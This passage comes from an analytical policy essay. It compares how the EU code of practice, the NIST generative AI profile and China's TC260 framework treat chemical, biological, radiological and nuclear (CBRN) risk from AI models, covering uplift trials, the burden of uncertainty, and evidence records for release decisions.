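The Chinese framework could be the strictest here, because this model contains the foundational knowledge that worried TC260. A developer that keeps textbooks in its training data should write down why it does not consider them sensitive.

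The EU code is clearest about the coaching model. Helping novices past a failing procedure lowers a barrier to entry, whether or not the help counts as information. The developer would write a scenario in which a novice gets stuck, test how much the model helps, and restrict the help if the gain were too large.

The NIST profile is harder to apply because its definition covers coaching only if coaching counts as information. A careful developer would still treat the coaching model as covered, because NIST suggests evaluating "risk-relevant capabilities" under the same CBRN tag, and troubleshooting is an obvious candidate. The Chinese framework's phrase "knowledge and capabilities" fits the model better, but the data exclusion would hardly change the model, whose advice rests on ordinary laboratory science.

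A developer could get an excellent result by testing its safeguards with openly malicious requests. But a novice with bad intentions would more likely ask why a harmless-sounding step had failed, so the test has to include such questions from both malicious novices and honest students. If the safeguards cannot distinguish between the two groups, the developer may have to check who its users are.

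The search model would look safe to anyone who inspected only its training data. The EU code addresses this in its glossary, which treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, and in Appendix 3, which requires tests that match the expected use, including tool access. If the developer added web search after release and this materially changed what the model could do, the developer would have to update its Model Report. Because the change was deliberate, it would have to finish the new assessment before offering the feature. Under recital (b), it should also consider software that customers could foreseeably connect to the model, such as a company's own library.

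The Chinese framework's data exclusion does not cover material the model looks up. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 also recommends checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities at deployment. Such a check could find a security flaw in the search tool, but probably not a dangerous paper among its results. The developer could therefore follow both recommendations without removing the risk that TC260 described.

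The most relevant advice in the NIST profile is to monitor a system's access to relevant data and tools. It is easy to miss because it appears in the explanation of the risk, not in a numbered action. Several numbered actions mention retrieval, including MP-1.1-001 and MS-2.5-005, but they are tagged for other risks, such as privacy and information integrity. A developer that followed only the actions tagged for CBRN risk would still review the search model's answers, which might reveal the problem, but none of those actions covers the search tool itself.

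The documents disagree about who is responsible for the design tool. Its developer has no duties under the EU code. If a large chatbot can operate the tool, the chatbot's developer is responsible, even though it may know much less about protein design than the tool's developer. If nobody connects the tool to a chatbot, nobody is responsible for it under the code, even though a trained biologist can use it directly.

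Under the Chinese framework, the tool's developer would presumably leave sensitive sequences out of the training data. The effect would be limited and easy to reverse, as it was in the experiments on viral proteins. Version 2.0 also warns of ethical risks in biology and genetics as biological information becomes more accessible, according to Sheehan and Singer. This warning is closer to the tool's field but concerns research ethics more than weapons. Under the NIST profile, a developer that accepted that the tool was in scope would assess whether it could help someone design new harmful agents, and would bring in national security professionals if the results were worrying.

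The three documents come closest to agreeing on models that assist experts. None of their definitions is limited to novices, although the NIST profile's explanation emphasizes people without scientific training. The EU code also counts the "number, capacity, and motivation" of malicious actors as a source of risk. A developer could argue that few specialists want to build a weapon, but those few would have more capacity and start much closer to success.

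A trial on novices would provide almost no information about this model, so the developer should choose participants who match its threat scenario, even when others are cheaper to recruit.

### Responsibility for content and responsibility for effect

Developers have two kinds of responsibility under these documents, one for what a model contains and outputs, and another for how the model changes what an attacker can do.

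An auditor can check content fairly directly by sampling the training data, repeating a set of requests and counting the refusals. People may disagree about which documents are sensitive, but once they agree on a rule, an auditor can check whether the developer followed it.

Capability uplift is harder to check than information access because the developer first has to decide who the attacker is, what they already have and which task matters. It then has to judge how far the result of a safe test applies to a real attack, and honest reviewers could draw different conclusions from the same trial.

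Each document combines the two:

- The NIST profile defines the risk mostly as content, with design capabilities added, and then suggests actions of both kinds.
- The EU code defines the risk as an effect, but its reporting rules also ask about content. The Model Report must describe the training data, list the topics on which the model should refuse, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can show what a test was like, but they say very little about uplift.
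- The Chinese framework names knowledge and capabilities together, while its best-known countermeasure deals with content.

A developer can therefore succeed at limiting a model's sensitive content and still fail to limit its effect. Suppose the developer removes 99 per cent of the sensitive documents from the coaching model's training data, and the model refuses 98 per cent of openly dangerous requests. The model could still raise novices' success rate from 2 to 6 per cent through ordinary troubleshooting, and the developer's content records would not show it.

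Conversely, suppose another developer leaves thousands of specialist papers in its training data, but its model is bad at using them. A very large trial finds that the model adds less than half a percentage point for novices and specialists alike. The developer does well when judged by the model's effect, but it has not followed TC260's recommendation to exclude sensitive data. It might also regret leaving the papers in if a better training method let the next model use them.

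Responsibility for a model's content is easier to accept than responsibility for its effect. The content work has a known cost, a small company can do it, and it produces numbers that look reassuring in an audit. A developer can also filter a dataset without secret intelligence about terrorists. But a company under commercial pressure may finish the content work and treat the question of effect as settled.

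The EU code makes the developer responsible for estimating the risk, acting on the estimate and revising it when circumstances change. If suppliers of synthetic DNA stopped checking orders, the coaching model could become more dangerous overnight without any change to the model, and the developer might have to restrict it. The developer does not control what suppliers do, but it does control its own judgement about the risk, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for that judgement. The code does not treat the report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing.

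### Who bears the burden of uncertainty

Uplift evidence is often inconclusive. Suppose the coaching model's developer decides that a rise of 3 percentage points in novices' success rate would be too much. In a trial with 150 people in each group, three succeed without the model (2 per cent) and six succeed with it (4 per cent). The measured gain is 2 points, but a simple 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 points worse to 6 points better, which includes both no gain and a gain above the developer's limit.

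If the developer must restrict the model only when a trial demonstrates uplift, it can release the model freely, because the interval includes zero. The public then bears the risk that the uplift is real. If the developer must instead demonstrate that the uplift is below 3 points, it cannot release the model freely, because the interval includes much larger gains. It is then held back even though the true uplift may be small.

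The stricter rule requires a large trial. By the usual sample-size formula, if the model truly added nothing, the developer would need about 340 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gain was below 3 points. If the model added 1 point, which is within the limit, the developer would need about 950 people per group. The largest laboratory trial so far had fewer than 80 per group.

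Under the NIST profile, a developer can choose either rule. The heading above the profile's safety measurements requires that a system "is demonstrated to be safe" and that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. The developer must therefore show that its system is safe, but it also decides how much risk to tolerate. NIST said it left room for judgement because the science of measuring AI risks was generally immature.

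Suggested action MS-1.1-009 is more useful. Under it, organisations document the risks they cannot measure, explain why, and "Include unmeasured risks in marginal risks". The profile does not explain this last phrase, but it most naturally means that a developer should not count an unmeasured risk as zero. The action refers to all generative AI risks, but NIST tagged it only for information integrity, which mainly concerns misinformation, so someone who searched the profile for CBRN actions would not find it.

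In recital (g) of the EU code, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where "the lack or quality of scientific data" prevents a complete assessment. The principle broadly means that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to do nothing about a serious danger. In practice, the recital only means that signatories should consider how quickly people are adopting models and how research is developing when they identify risks. This changes little for CBRN, because they must identify that risk anyway.

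The code's measures on accepting risk matter more. Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, so the burden is on the developer. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for tests that missed some of the model's capabilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that attackers might defeat. In the example, the developer would have to account for the possible gain of 6 points as well as the measured gain of 2.

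A small trial with no significant result would also be poor support for release. The code's glossary mentions sufficiently large samples and statistical power as ways to show a test is sound. If the developer could not find a qualified outside evaluator, it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty of going without one.

Even so, the developer sets its own risk tiers and safety margin, although it must justify them to the AI Office. It therefore has a large say in how much it has to prove.

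Under the precautionary approach, a regulator that insisted on near-certainty could block almost any capable model, because no trial can prove that uplift is exactly zero. The code avoids this extreme by calling for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and allowing steps short of a ban. The coaching model's developer could limit detailed laboratory help to vetted users, test that restriction and reassess the risk. Honest students without an institution's backing would then lose some help because the risk is uncertain, which seems acceptable if the restriction is narrow but not if it covers most of biology.

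The Chinese framework's weapons entry and data recommendation do not address inconclusive trials. A developer that excludes data avoids this problem because it acts without waiting for evidence of uplift. This is a form of precaution, but it only addresses content. Scientists lose useful knowledge even if it would never have helped an attacker, and the public still bears the uncertainty about what the coaching model can do.

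### One evidence file for all three documents

A developer could keep one evidence file for all three documents, as long as it did not present records about content as proof of effect. The EU's Model Report is the best starting point, because its requirements are the most detailed. The file would have to contain:

- A description of each version of the model, the tools and collections it can use, and the reasons for treating it as inside or outside each document's scope.
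- A record of the training data, including its sources, the filtering rules, the filter's error rates and the reasons for keeping doubtful material. This would support the Chinese exclusion and the data reviews that NIST suggests.
- Results from dangerous and ordinary requests, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and samples of what the search tool returned.
- Threat scenarios that identify the attackers, their baseline and the point at which they get stuck. Between them, the documents call for scenarios about novices, specialists and extremist groups, laboratory accidents, radiological weapons and missiles.
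- Uplift results that give the success rates with and without the model, the uncertainty, the kind of people tested, and the gain over both ordinary search and existing models. Where the developer did not run a trial, it should explain what evidence it used instead.
- The decision to release, including the risk limit, the safety margin, the names of those who approved it and the conditions that would make them reconsider. For the Chinese framework, the developer could add a grade on the five-level scale that SESEC describes.
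- Records from after release, such as incidents, near misses, new tools and changes to the safeguards. Geopolitechs includes logging during operation among the Chinese recommendations, so the same logs could serve both purposes.

A developer that keeps one file for several frameworks would have to apply the strictest timetable to all of it. Under the EU code, developers normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months and keep the main technical documentation for at least ten years after release. The NIST profile suggests a retention policy for test records but sets no period.

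Some developers already organise their work in the code's terms. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full systemic risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Its risk process applies before and after deployment. A yearly assessment alone would not satisfy the code, because a signatory must complete one before each new model goes on the market.

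The parts of the file about effect would probably be the weakest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published safety policies. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17 per cent, and the best marks from across the industry came to only 39 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for risk governance. One possible reason, according to the study, is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still be in development. The scores cover all the risks in those policies, not only CBRN, and they measure what companies promised, which may differ from what they did.

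The study also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. A dated record of changes would make this easier to notice. The EU code requires developers to keep such a record, with reasons for the changes, whenever they update their safety framework or Model Report.

Secrecy is a harder problem for a shared file. The scenarios, test questions and list of flagged documents could help an attacker, so the developer would have to keep them in a restricted annex and publish only a summary. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report without redactions, but the code allows redactions that national security laws require. A developer that had tested its model on classified nuclear questions might have to withhold those results, and the AI Office would lack some of the best evidence on nuclear risk.

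Even with a complete file, reviewers could reach different verdicts. An EU reviewer could find the textbook model's risk acceptable, while someone applying the Chinese recommendation strictly could object to the model's training data. The EU code would not require the company to compile a file for the design tool. A chatbot developer that wanted to connect the tool to its own model would need the tool's data records and specialist assessment, and could make access to them a condition of the contract.
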